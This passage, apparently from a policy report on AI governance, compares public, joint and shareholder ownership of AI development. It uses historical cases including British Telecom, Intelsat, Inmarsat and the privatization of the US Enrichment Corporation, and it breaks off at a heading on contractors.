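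The rest of the work costs far more. Developers need chips for experiments and failed runs, researchers who can command very high salaries, and datacenters to serve their customers. Stargate, the building programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion for about 10 gigawatts of capacity, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, which is twice NASA's annual budget. In November 2026 Asianet Newsable reported that the International Energy Agency expected $4 trillion of datacenter-related investment by 2030.

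If a joint project spent $100 billion a year and members paid in proportion to their equity, the United States, with 52% under MacAskill's draft, would owe $52 billion a year, and a member with 3% would owe $3 billion. Legislatures would have to approve these sums every year, probably for several years before the project had much to sell. During those years, members would be most likely to refuse to put in more capital, as Inmarsat's investors did.

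### A drain, an income or a sale

The project could earn a lot once it had good models. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026, compared with Landsat's sales of about $10 million a year. The $100 billion is revenue before costs, and the companies are spending heavily, but AI developers already have paying customers, whereas EOSAT had to look for them.

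That would protect a project from Landsat's troubles but expose it to USEC's. If the project had $100 billion in revenue and investors valued it at ten times that, the American share would be worth $520 billion, more than a quarter of the federal deficit in fiscal 2025. A finance minister could count that money in the first budget after a sale, but the lost earnings would come later. If a less careful owner caused an accident, no budget would show the cost until the accident happened.

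A project could also neglect its public purpose while remaining publicly owned. EOSAT stopped taking pictures that had no buyer. An AI project that had to fund itself from revenue would have similar reasons to delay safety research that no customer had ordered, or to release a model before testing was finished. Members could reduce this pressure by paying for safety work and access for poorer countries from a separate fund, with several years' money committed in advance.

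Licensing and chip controls need much less public money, so a government would save little by ending them. But it can raise money by relaxing them, as the United States has sought to do by taking a share of revenue from chip exports it had restricted.

### Leaving the bill to shareholders

One way to avoid these pressures is to keep AI development off public budgets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of a host country, most likely the United States, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. In one version, a single foreign country could own up to about 20%. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the host could reserve these high-vote shares for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.

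The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. To make the promise believable, the company could place some datacenters abroad. Bostrom also considers giving foreign countries cryptographic keys, so that enough of them acting together could halt the American datacenters if the US government broke its promise.

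The proposal's great practical advantage is that private investors are already paying for AI development. It relies on existing company law, while a treaty could take years to negotiate. The leading AI companies would also resist it less than a takeover. Bostrom hopes that rival countries would race less hard if they owned part of the leading company. He also argues that the proposal would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The figure is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

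Those figures are a weak argument for the plan because both describe extreme inequality. They also have little bearing on a joint project like MacAskill's, which would have several owners and share some profits with countries outside it.

Bostrom himself raises several difficulties. Taxes on the company would go mainly to the host country. China would probably continue its own projects even if it held shares, because Washington could still restrict what the company sold abroad. If AI advanced very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and officials might have to work inside the company. The more control they took, the less investors would trust the promise not to interfere.

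Another objection is that the investors Bostrom counts on to protect the company would also have reason to fight a pause in development. He wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will oppose a government seizure. These people would also lose money if a government paused development for safety reasons, and they could use the same influence against the pause, even though Bostrom would let the host government keep the legal power to order one.

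Wide ownership would not necessarily bring wide control, either. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no say, according to *Fortune*. A trust whose members are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly elects most of the board, and one share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This may shield the company from investors who want faster releases. But a foreign government that bought shares would get a claim on the profits and hardly any of the influence that Bostrom hopes would make that government less inclined to race.

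Private money would also leave some work undone, because investors have little reason to pay for research that helps every developer equally. Governments could buy that work without owning the company. In the early 1990s NASA agreed to buy $43.5 million of ocean data from a satellite that Orbital Sciences had not yet built, and the company used the agreement to raise private money for the satellite. An AI developer could sell safety research or access for poor countries on similar terms if the government committed to buying, which Congress refused to do for Landsat in 1984.

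## When governing opinion turns against state ownership

From the 1980s, governments sold public enterprises far more often than before, and they sold profitable ones as well as failing ones. Many of their leaders had come to believe that the state was a bad owner, regardless of its finances.

The argument against state ownership was partly about incentives. A private company that wastes money loses value on the stock market and may go bankrupt or be bought by someone who will run it better. A state enterprise faces neither risk, and ministers can make it keep an unneeded plant open or hold down its prices before an election. The argument was also about competition. Companies have to improve when their customers can go elsewhere, which customers cannot do if the law gives the state a monopoly. The first argument supports selling the company and the second supports letting rivals in, and a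 government can do either without the other.

Where governing opinion opposes state ownership, the burden of proof shifts to the defenders of a public system. They have to show that a company could not do the job, even if critics have not shown that the system is failing.

### British Telecom

Thatcher's Conservatives barely mentioned privatization in their 1979 manifesto. *The Privatisation of British Telecom (1984)*, a case study by the Institute for Government, reports that in 1978 the economist Stephen Littlechild cut a chapter on privatization from a book of policy options for fear that nobody would take the book seriously. In 1984 the government sold the national telephone company, British Telecom (BT), in what was then the world's largest share issue.

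BT's need for money did much to persuade ministers to sell it. The company had to modernize its network, and hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a telephone, but anything it borrowed counted as government borrowing, which ministers had promised to control. Before they settled on a sale, they looked for a way round this and were sympathetically considering a new kind of loan that BT had proposed (Hansard (1981)). When the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, announced in July 1982 that the government would sell up to 51% of the company, he said that BT's borrowing would then be free of Treasury control (Hansard (1982)). Parker (2016), in *Privatization of the UK's Public Utilities*, names BT's need for finance as one of two developments that made the sale of utilities government policy. The other was a Cabinet Office study of whether the public could be protected from a privately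 owned monopoly.

Nick Monck, a Treasury official, suggested estimating what the nationalized industries were worth inside the public sector and outside it. Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, refused because his reasons for selling them were philosophical. This is the best evidence that belief motivated the sales, since a government interested only in money would have wanted the estimates. The story comes from a 2010 reunion of ministers and officials, so it may have been embellished over time.

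The government sold 50.2% of BT in November 1984, according to Tribune's *Thatcher's War on the Internet* (2022), a critical account. The percentage mattered because a company left the public accounts once the government held less than half of it. Officials had discovered this by accident in 1979, when they sold shares in the oil company BP, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *The mother of all privatizations*. Ministers also doubted that investors would buy more of BT at once.

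The rest of the design became a template. A new regulator applied a rule, devised by Littlechild, that the average price of BT's main services could rise each year by no more than inflation minus three percentage points. With inflation at 5%, BT could raise these prices by an average of 2%, and it kept whatever it saved by cutting costs faster than the rule required. The government also sold shares to the public and offered free shares to employees, over 90% of whom took them. Lawson hoped that the new shareholders would be unlikely to vote for a Labour Party that promised to renationalize the company.

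The government gave competition less attention. It had licensed one rival, Mercury, which served a small niche. In February 1984 a minister rejected selling BT in separate parts, partly because the terms would not have been good for the Treasury (Hansard (1984)). Investors will usually pay more for a monopoly than for several companies that have to compete, so a government that wants a high price has a reason to neglect competition, which is half of the case for privatization.

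### How the idea reached other countries and technologies

In *Privatisation*, Redwood recalls that Thatcher brought him into Downing Street after the 1983 election to help expand the privatisation programme. By his figures, annual sales rose from under £1 billion to £4.3 billion in 1984 and £9 billion in 1987. Other governments followed. In *The International Monetary Fund and the Global Spread of Privatization*, Brune, Garrett and Kogut (2004) count more than 8,000 sales worldwide between 1985 and 1999, worth $1.1 trillion in 1985 dollars.

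International lenders helped spread the policy. Insiders credit a 1985 speech in Seoul by the US treasury secretary, James Baker, with the idea of making loans conditional on privatization. The International Monetary Fund later made privatization a standard condition of some of its loans. The Reagan administration had few state companies to sell, but it applied the same beliefs to technology by letting private satellites compete with Intelsat and trying to transfer Landsat to private operators.

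Telephone privatization also changed who owned the satellite organizations. BT was the British signatory of both Intelsat and Inmarsat. Signatories that were government departments could accept a modest return for the sake of foreign policy or national prestige, but a signatory with shareholders would find that harder to justify.

In February 1997, 69 governments agreed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their telecommunications markets. The agreement put treaty organizations at a disadvantage, though it did not require anyone to privatize. The American regulator, the FCC, began to presume that satellites licensed by other WTO members could serve American customers, but it did not extend this presumption to Intelsat or Inmarsat, which belonged to no single country. The ORBIT Act of 2000 then required Intelsat's successor to come under the jurisdiction of a country that had signed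 the agreement.

### Belief, debt and imitation

The idea spread while many governments were in debt and stock markets were booming, so one country's history can't show how much the belief itself mattered. *Privatisation Around the World* (Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco, 2001) compares 34 countries between 1977 and 1999. Its data cover 589 country-years (one country in one year), of which 251 had at least one major sale. Right-wing governments were in office in 40% of the country-years with sales and 27% of those without. Public debt was also higher in the country-years with sales, by 11.6% of GDP.

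To separate these influences, the researchers used a probit model, which adds up the factors in a score and converts the score into a probability:

P(sale) = Φ(aR + bD + other factors).

R is 1 under a right-wing government and 0 otherwise, D is the previous year's debt as a percentage of GDP, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score of zero into a probability of 50%. The other factors include income, growth, elections, the stock market and the country's legal tradition. The ratio a/b is the extra debt that would raise the chance of a sale as much as a right-wing government does.

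| Sample | a | b | Chance of a sale under the right, if otherwise 50% | Extra debt with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | 0.32 | 0.0053 | 63% | 60% of GDP |
| OECD members only | 0.60 | 0.0624 | 73% | 10% of GDP |

In the rich democracies, having a right-wing government mattered about as much as a moderate rise in debt. When right-wing governments there sold state assets, they also raised more money, by roughly 0.4% of GDP a year. The estimate for all 34 countries is less certain, because it is not statistically significant at the usual level when the model gives each country its own baseline.

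A government's party is also an imperfect measure of its belief in privatization. A Labour government began the sales in New Zealand, which raised more relative to its economy than any other country in the sample. Once the left also favors privatization, comparing left-wing and right-wing governments will understate the influence of that belief. Bortolotti and colleagues found that privatization revenue relative to GDP varied more over time than between countries. This suggests a worldwide trend, but in these data a trend in opinion would look much like a trend in share prices.

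Brune and colleagues studied lenders' role in privatization in 96 countries. For every dollar a country owed the IMF in the early 1980s, it sold about 50 cents more in state assets by 1999. Debts to the World Bank, which enforced its conditions less strictly, had no such effect. The number of sales rose only slightly with IMF debt, so the researchers think the debt mainly raised sale prices, because investors expected a government under IMF supervision to stick to its reforms. Each additional 1% of GDP in budget deficit also went with about 0.3% of GDP in extra sales over the 15 years studied.

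*The Worldwide Diffusion of Market-Oriented Infrastructure Reform, 1977–1999* (Henisz, Zelner and Guillén, 2005) studies how countries imitated one another in reforming telephones and electricity. It covers up to 71 countries and uses a probit model to follow four reforms together: selling the state company, separating the regulator from the government, freeing the regulator from political influence, and letting competitors in. It finds that countries responded to pressure from lenders, to what their peers had come to regard as proper, and to what their trade rivals were doing. Pressure from lenders made majority privatization and a separate regulator more likely, but not competition or an independent regulator, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The same article reports that a related study by Henisz, Holburn and Zelner found investors were 63% more likely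 to face later government interference where lenders had pressed unusually hard for reform. Governments seem to be less committed to policies that others urge on them.

Governments were not following the evidence. Brune and colleagues point out that most research favouring privatization appeared after the governments of the late 1980s and early 1990s had made their choice, and that the early British research found improvements only where real competition came with the sale.

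These studies provide little evidence about strategic technologies. Most of the sales were of telephone companies, banks, power stations and other such assets. The 34 countries do not include the United States, which owned or led nearly all of the arrangements compared in this report. None of the models includes a military threat, and none could count the end of an export control, because ending one does not involve a sale.

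### Nuclear power in 1954 and 1964

A better test is a reversal that took place before the privatization wave. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held the federal nuclear monopoly, which covered reactors because they produce plutonium. Congress loosened the monopoly in steps:

| Law | Power reactors | Nuclear fuel | Enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|---|
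| 1946 | Federal monopoly | Federal | Federal |
| 1954 | Private companies allowed, under licence | Federal, leased to users | Federal |
| 1964 | Unchanged | Private ownership allowed, later required for power reactors | Federal, enriching customers' own uranium for a fee from 1969 |
| 1992 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Leased to USEC, which the government sold in 1998 |

President Eisenhower gave his reasons for letting companies invest in power reactors in a message to Congress in February 1954. Several companies were already studying the reactors, largely at their own expense, and would probably do more if the law allowed it. He wanted the industry to develop as normally as possible, under rules that protected security and public health. He also noted that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, which weakened the case for the old secrecy.

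The reasons for the 1964 law were more technical. The AEC argued that licences could keep fuel secure without federal ownership, that the government should stop tying up money in fuel it leased to power companies, and that nuclear power should pay its own costs as coal did.

Both laws were in force long before Thatcher or Reagan took office, so this reversal did not require the ideology of the 1980s. But there was a simpler preference for private business. In 1953 Eisenhower had cited the expansion of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, as an example of "creeping socialism". Many Democrats wanted the government to build power reactors itself, and they called the 1954 bill a giveaway of something taxpayers had paid for. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill for a federal reactor programme, but the House rejected it.

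Britain and France also wanted electricity from reactors in the 1950s, but both had nationalized their power companies after the war, and public bodies built and ran their nuclear stations. All three countries moved nuclear technology out of purely military use, but opinion about ownership largely decided who would run the civilian part.

Even under private ownership, the nuclear industry in the United States did not cover all its costs. The AEC supported research and waived some fuel charges, and in 1957 Congress limited what companies would have to pay after an accident.

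### A reason to leave, or a way of leaving

The later reversals fit the same pattern. GPS is the clearest evidence that the ideology did not prevail everywhere. At the height of the privatization wave, the US government stopped blurring the civilian signal but kept the satellites. CoCom and the limits on encryption involved no enterprise to sell, so a dislike of state ownership had little relevance to them, although a general faith in markets may have made exporters' complaints more persuasive.

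Opinion against state ownership mostly affected how Intelsat's members gave up public control. Competition had weakened the case for a public system, but the members could still have accepted the 1996 compromise. They chose to turn Intelsat into a company instead, because prevailing opinion made that seem the normal solution and American market rules made it profitable.

Presidents had wanted private companies to enrich uranium long before the sale of USEC. Nixon announced in 1969 that the federal plants should eventually pass to the private sector, and in 1975 Ford asked Congress to let companies build the next ones with federal guarantees. Congress did not pass Ford's bill, so a president's belief in private ownership was not enough in the 1970s. By the 1990s that belief was no longer confined to one party, and Clinton, a Democrat, approved the sale.

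Opposition to state ownership probably mattered most in the case of Landsat. The Reagan administration pressed for a transfer to the private sector that its own commissioned studies did not support, and Congress undid it eight years later. When a government gives up ownership mainly out of conviction, the decision may be easier to reverse than one forced by competitors, because the conditions that made public ownership sensible are still there.

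### Governments start buying again

Opinion can also turn in favour of the state. Ownership of British steel has changed repeatedly as governing opinion shifted: Labour nationalized most of the industry in 1951, the Conservatives began selling it in 1953, Labour took it back in 1967, and Thatcher sold it in 1988. *The New Wave of Nationalization* (Mulder, 2026) lists steelmaking and the railways among Britain's recent nationalizations.

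Mulder, a historian, describes the present wave of nationalizations as the fourth in a century, after those of the 1930s, the late 1940s and the 1970s. He estimates that governments nationalized assets worth $239 billion to $544 billion between 2016 and 2026. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has taken over ports, factories and consumer businesses worth more than $48 billion. France and Germany have taken over energy companies, and the United States has taken a dominant stake in its only rare-earth producer.

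These sums are still small beside the sales of the 1980s and 1990s. Brune and colleagues counted $1.1 trillion in sales, which is about $73 billion a year, or roughly $220 billion a year at today's prices. Mulder estimates seizures at $24 billion to $54 billion a year. The comparison is rough because sale proceeds are easier to measure than the value of seized property.

Mulder attributes the new wave of nationalization to rivalry between states, disrupted commodity markets, investment in renewable energy and a growing conviction that it is a useful tool. Inflation helps, because it reduces the real cost of compensating owners. Success also encourages imitation, as it did with privatization. The 1970s wave ended after the US central bank began raising interest rates in 1979. Many governments had borrowed to compensate owners, and as their debts became more expensive they began selling what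 they had taken. On this account, opinion about ownership depends partly on borrowing costs and security fears, so treating it as an independent cause is risky.

### Who should own AI

Public ownership of AI companies now has supporters in both parties in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the idea, senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of the profits. The administration already has stakes or special voting rights in about a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel.

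Supporters of public ownership argue that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of AI companies, a public stake would give everyone part of the gain. The Norwegian state does something similar with oil, owning two thirds of the main producer, Equinor, and saving its oil income in a national fund. Supporters also say a public owner could put safety ahead of profit and would have a say in decisions that affect national security. Others want governments to build public models alongside private ones, as Swiss universities did with Apertus, an open-weight model released in 2025.

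R Street makes four main objections. Officials would choose which companies and methods to support, though some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. The United States would lose the private investment and experimentation that put it ahead of other countries. Finally, a government with a stake in AI models could influence what they tell people. R Street notes that the administration has used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. R Street prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

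The danger to free speech is the objection most specific to AI, since BT carried its customers' conversations but did not compose them, as AI systems do. The argument from competition is less complete, because R Street says little about the risk that companies racing one another will neglect safety, which more competition could make worse. The record of privatization also suggests that competition matters more than who holds the shares, so a government could take a minority stake in several rival companies and keep most of what R Street values.

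State ownership is harder to defend as a way to control AI. Shares give a government a claim on profits and some votes, but no special ability to judge whether a model is safe. A government that owned half of an AI company would also earn money from releases that its own regulators might want to delay. Governments that both invested in Intelsat and regulated it had a similar conflict of interest, and many protected their investment.

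Buying half of a company valued at $1 trillion would cost the government $500 billion, close to Mulder's highest estimate for everything nationalized worldwide over ten years. A later government with different beliefs or a large deficit could sell the shares within months, because a market for them would already exist.

A joint project like MacAskill's would be better protected against a change of opinion in one country, since its voting rule would stop any single government from privatizing it. Bortolotti and Pinotti (2003) found a comparable effect within states in *The Political Economy of Privatization*. Among 21 industrialized countries, those where one party can govern alone privatized sooner and more than those where several parties have to agree. But the privatization wave reached most rich democracies within about 15 years. If opinion moved that way again, the founders' governments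 might all change their minds at about the same time, and the voting rule would then only delay a sale.

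## When those who run the arrangement stand to own its successor

A government that wants to sell a public enterprise usually asks its managers for advice, because they know its costs, its customers and the state of its equipment better than any minister. But those managers may also expect shares in the company that replaces it, or much higher pay for running that company.

This kind of capture starts with managers, or members that have invested in a pooled system, who hold information that outsiders cannot easily check. They propose an exit or back someone else's proposal. They help choose the form of the exit, which settles who can buy and on what terms, and then receive shares or posts in the successor. They can do this without lying or breaking the law, because people readily believe in a plan that would make them richer.

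The chief executive's reward can be tiny compared with the public's loss. Suppose one plan would bring the government $1.9 billion but eliminate his job, while another would bring $1.8 billion and raise his pay by $1 million a year. If he talks ministers into the second plan, the public loses $100 million.

Managers also do well out of sound decisions, so a reward does not prove capture. The evidence is stronger if they pressed to end pooled or state control before competitors or budget cuts gave anyone else a reason to want that, or if nobody independent checked their claims. Later results also help. If the new company's shares rise sharply soon after a sale, the government probably sold too cheaply. If the plan fails for a reason that critics gave beforehand, its proponents were either biased or mistaken, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

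### What signatories earned from satellites

Intelsat and Inmarsat were each based on two agreements, as Bochinger (2000) explains in *The Implications of the Privatization of Space Telecommunications on International Organizations*. Governments ratified a treaty, and the signatories supplied the capital under a separate operating agreement. Governments could set policy but depended on the signatories for money, and they were not liable for what the signatories owed.

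The signatories profited from this. By 1997 they were receiving a set return of 15% to 20% a year on their capital, according to Gleason, the Commerce Department official, although Intelsat could borrow at much lower rates. When borrowing left the two organizations with more revenue than the set rate allowed them to pay out, they raised the rate.

That return is less scandalous than it looks, because it was mostly the signatories' own money coming back to them. A signatory's investment was supposed to match its use of the satellites. If its share of both is s, the organization's running costs are C, its capital is K and the rate of return is r, the signatory pays s(C + rK) in charges and gets srK back, so its net cost is sC whatever the rate. But a higher rate also raised the wholesale price, and a signatory with a monopoly at home could pass the increase on to its customers as if it were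 a cost.

The larger gains were probably in reselling. Gleason cites the economist Leonard Waverman's figures for one telephone circuit in 1992:

| Stage | Dollars per year | Multiple of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Intelsat | 1,000 | – |
| Intelsat's charge to the signatory | 3,300 | 3.3 |
| Comsat's charge to American operators | 12,000 | 3.6 |
| Price to the American end user | 37,512 | 3.1 |

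These prices include costs as well as profits, since the later stages had to cover ground stations, national networks and staff. Still, Waverman estimated that a European customer paid $73,428 for a circuit on the same satellites, almost twice the American price. Differences in cost are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Signatories with monopolies at home therefore had good reason to keep the treaty organizations as they were. Comsat said in 1994 that it charged $236 for ten minutes of television transmission, while Indonesia charged $1,700 and Pakistan $1,000. When the United States asked Inmarsat's members in February 1996 to study full privatization, a large majority refused and insisted that Inmarsat remain an intergovernmental organization. Some of them sincerely feared for services to poor countries. But capture by those who run an arrangement can preserve it as well as end it, and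 here it probably helped to delay privatization.

### Inmarsat and its affiliate

The largest signatories wanted something else. They used Inmarsat most, so they had to supply most of the capital for any expansion, even one they thought wasteful. Comsat's share was about 23%. Smaller members could vote for generous plans knowing others would pay for most of them. A signatory that wanted its money back had little chance to sell its stake.

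In the early 1990s several companies, including Iridium and Globalstar, planned satellite networks for hand-held telephones. Six large Inmarsat signatories, including Comsat, proposed to enter this market through a new, wholly independent company. Many smaller signatories objected. The compromise was an affiliate, ICO Global Communications, which Inmarsat's members approved in December 1994. Inmarsat held about 10% of it and the signatories held most of the rest. Outside investors could hold no more than 30% of the voting shares.

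One term of the deal looks like capture. Inmarsat was to pay its signatories a return on their investment in ICO before ICO made a profit or even began service. The signatories would thus use a treaty organization's income, much of it from ships, to reduce their own risk in a private venture.

American officials feared favouritism of this sort. They would support ICO only if it kept its accounts and staff separate from Inmarsat's, received no subsidy from Inmarsat, and did not use its name or treaty privileges. They also worried that governments whose telephone companies owned part of ICO would keep its rivals out of their markets. The members accepted many of these conditions, but in September 1995 the administration told the FCC that it still feared hidden subsidies. American officials had their own interest in the matter, since the FCC had licensed three of ICO's rivals.

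Two large signatories then said they would not pay for a fourth generation of Inmarsat satellites. Inmarsat began launching the third generation only in 1996, and those satellites would last at least 13 years, so the organization was in no immediate danger. The refusal was mainly a way to force a decision about the organization's structure. It may also have been sensible, because the rules made large signatories pay for everyone's plans.

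Even so, they could not impose a solution. In May 1997 Inmarsat's council, where votes were weighted by investment, considered three plans, and none won the 66% of votes it needed. "New Inmarsat", which would have created a company owned mainly by the existing signatories, got slightly more than half, so a minority was able to block it. The American plan for an immediate public share offering got slightly more than a third.

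Governments agreed on a restructuring in 1998, and Inmarsat became a company in April 1999. The signatories, which had supplied the capital, exchanged their investments for shares. In 2003 two private equity firms, Apax and Permira, led a purchase of the company for about $1.5 billion, which let most of the former signatories sell their shares. New competitors and the unfair rules on capital are enough to explain why the large signatories wanted to leave, but their interest as future owners better explains why the company began with so few outside shareholders.

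The public duty survived. IMSO, the body that remained, supervises the satellite part of the ships' distress system through a contract with the company. This duty was easier to protect than Intelsat's promise to connect the whole world at fair prices, because whether a ship's distress call gets through is a yes-or-no question.

ICO filed for bankruptcy in August 1999 without having launched its service. Its owners had expected to profit from their position but lost a great deal of money, so insiders' eventual profit or loss is a poor guide to their motives.

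### How USEC's managers helped to choose its owners

The case for capture is stronger at USEC, the American uranium enrichment company, because the people who advised on the sale had more to gain personally. The 1992 act required USEC, then a new government corporation, to run itself as a business and prepare for a sale. Under a 1996 act, the sale had to keep the company viable for the long term, keep its two plants in Ohio and Kentucky running, and protect the domestic uranium industry. The government was to seek the highest price only once those conditions were met.

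Much of what is known about the choice of buyer comes from the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), the record of a hearing held 21 months after the sale. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, brought extracts from the board's secret transcripts, which the union had obtained through a lawsuit. The union, which had opposed the sale, chose the extracts, but nobody at the hearing disputed their wording.

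USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, had worked at the investment bank Smith Barney when it recommended taking the enrichment business out of the government. American law forbids officials to take part in decisions in which they have a financial interest unless they get a waiver. In September 1995 Timbers asked USEC's chairman, William Rainer, for a waiver covering the method of sale and the selection of directors for the private company, and Rainer granted it the next day.

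GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1995), published eleven days before Timbers made his request, had advised Congress to put the Treasury in charge of the sale. GAO also suggested a clawback, a clause that would give the government more money if the company proved worth more than its price. Congress gave the Treasury the final say, but USEC's board still compared the offers and made the first choice.

USEC's advisers sent information to more than 50 possible buyers and received two firm bids. Both were leveraged buyouts, in which the buyer borrows much of the price against the company it is buying. Timbers favoured selling shares to the public. Gary Gensler of the Treasury told the committee how that plan compared with the better bid, from a group led by the investment firm Carlyle:

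| | Public share offering | Carlyle's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $500 million | $1.2 billion, plus $355 million in preferred stock |
| Credit rating | BBB+ | BBB (expected) |
| Job cuts in the first two years | About 500 | About 1,400 after new jobs |
| Expected net proceeds | About $40 million higher | Lower, with $100 million held back for up to six years |

On these figures, the share offering was the better choice, and an official with nothing to gain could have chosen it. The problem was the company's prospects. USEC's plants dated from the 1950s and used enormous amounts of electricity. Timbers promised to replace them with a laser process called AVLIS, on which the Energy Department had already spent $1.7 billion. Both groups of bidders told the board they would limit or delay spending on AVLIS.

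One director, Christopher Coburn, pointed out that the board had relied on a single source for its faith in AVLIS and that apparently independent outsiders now disagreed. Rainer said there was no time to bring in an independent expert and asked management to respond to its competitors' criticisms instead. Timbers told the board, "I'm very biased", and said that six outside studies supported the technology. The union later obtained one of them, a 1994 draft, which found that an AVLIS plant would usually take 16 to 18 years to recover its costs. J.P. Morgan, the bank the board used as its independent adviser, also dismissed the bidders' doubts. It would earn a further $7.5 million if a sale went through, which gave it a reason to want a sale, though not necessarily the share offering.

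USEC abandoned AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after investors bought the shares. Timbers said the process worked but could not earn an adequate return, which was close to what the bidders had suspected.

Gensler testified that the board approved the offering unanimously on 11 June 1998. Miller testified that at a later meeting, on 22 July, it voted three to one, with one abstention. Between the two meetings, Senator Pete Domenici, a co-author of the 1996 act, warned that the sale could endanger a disarmament agreement with Russia. William Burton, a director, asked for a briefing from national security officials, but the board heard from the company's own lawyer instead.

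Timbers had earned $325,000 a year as a public official. In February 1999 the private company's board raised his salary to $600,000. He also received a bonus of $617,625 and stock that was worth about $900,000 by late 1999. He told the committee that an outside firm had compared his pay with that at similar companies. As a precaution, the Treasury had frozen executive salaries for six months after the sale, kept the federal directors off the new board and allowed only one manager to join it. His raise came as soon as the freeze ended. When the union asked for a prosecution, the Justice Department replied that any case would fail because Timbers had obtained a waiver.

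Congress had ordered the sale and several presidents had wanted it, so none of this shows that managers caused it. But a man with a large personal stake was allowed to judge his rivals' evidence. The Treasury's case for lower debt and fewer job cuts did not depend on AVLIS, so an honest review might have led to the same choice. It might also have led the board to ask whether the company could survive in private hands.

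### What the public received and kept

The Treasury received about $1.9 billion for USEC, some $800 million more than an earlier estimate, so insiders did not get it cheaply. GAO attributes the difference to the Treasury's leading role. About $1.4 billion came from selling the shares, and $500 million was money that USEC borrowed and paid to the Treasury. Timbers told Congress that taxpayers had received over $3 billion, but that figure includes $1.2 billion in cash that the corporation already held at the Treasury.

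The shares sold for $14.25 in July 1998 and were worth about $4.50 in April 2000. Investors had paid too much, which is strong evidence that the government did not sell to friends at a low price.

But the government had also made USEC more attractive to buyers. It kept responsibility for pollution that predated the corporation and leased it the plants on favourable terms. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), the Energy Department had transferred about 73 million pounds of uranium to USEC by 1998. At roughly $10 a pound, that was worth about $730 million, more than a third of the proceeds from the sale.

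### Profit and Russian warheads

In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, diluted into reactor fuel, over 20 years for about $12 billion. The deal would destroy enough material for some 20,000 warheads and give Russia's nuclear workers a legitimate income. USEC was the American buyer.

USEC's duty to buy enrichment from Russia conflicted with its interest in profit. It was committed to buying 5.5 million units a year at about $88 each. Miller estimated that, for most of the year, USEC could make another unit at its own plants for about $60. On that estimate, buying from Russia cost USEC $154 million a year more than making the units itself ((88 − 60) × 5.5 million). Shelby Brewer, a nuclear industry executive, put the cost of making a unit at $75, which would reduce the annual loss to about $72 million. He also doubted that USEC could have bought enough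 cheap electricity to replace the Russian supply. If it couldn't, it might have lost nothing by buying from Russia.

A public owner could have accepted such a loss for the sake of disarmament, but shareholders had no reason to. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made this argument before the sale, which he had opposed as chairman of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. But he also told the committee that USEC, while still owned by the government, had turned down a Russian offer of more uranium and paid to keep the matter secret. Public ownership had not protected the deal once USEC's managers were preparing the corporation for sale to investors.

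The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* traces the conflict back to 1993, when an Energy Department official, Philip Sewell, negotiated a contract that let USEC receive Russia's uranium and put off paying for part of it, perhaps until 2013. He joined USEC several months later. The article's author had lobbied officials over the sale of USEC. Sewell's move does not show that he had a job in mind when he negotiated, but the terms favoured his future employer, and Congress had to change them in 1996 so that Russia could sell that part of the uranium itself.

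Russia then had to compete with USEC, which planned to sell its own stockpile quickly. Prices fell, and Russia stopped its deliveries. The United States had to spend $325 million on unsold Russian uranium to restart them. In 1999 USEC threatened to give up its role unless the government paid it $200 million. The energy secretary replied that it might not need any money, and USEC stayed on without the payment. GAO found that the committee meant to oversee USEC had no plan for replacing USEC and kept no minutes.

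USEC also escaped its promise to the Treasury to run both plants until 2005. The promise lapsed if its credit rating fell below investment grade. On 3 February 2000 USEC announced that it would buy back shares, and a rating agency downgraded it the next day. Critics accused USEC of engineering the downgrade. Timbers replied that the agencies cared far more about a forecast 60% fall in earnings, and that a cut in the dividend would save about as much as the buyback cost. His explanation is plausible, but the Treasury had written a promise that a struggling company could easily escape. USEC stopped enriching uranium in Ohio in 2001, and GAO reports that the Energy Department then paid the company for ten years to look after the idle plant.

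The best defence of the sale is that the disarmament deal worked. Officials from three government bodies told GAO in 2000 that USEC had performed satisfactorily, and the last of the 500 tonnes arrived as reactor fuel in December 2013. By then USEC had closed its remaining plant. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

The bankruptcy came fifteen years after the board meetings of 1998 and cannot be blamed on them alone. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had shut reactors in Japan and reduced demand, and European competitors used much cheaper technology. But USEC never replaced its old plants, which was the problem the bidders had raised. The sale had brought in nearly $4 billion at today's prices, and the government has since paid to rebuild the enrichment capacity that was lost. In 2019 it gave Centrus a contract worth about $115 million to build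 a small set of centrifuges. In January 2026 the Energy Department announced awards of $2.7 billion over ten years to expand enrichment, shared equally by a Centrus subsidiary and two other companies.

### Contractors to an AI project

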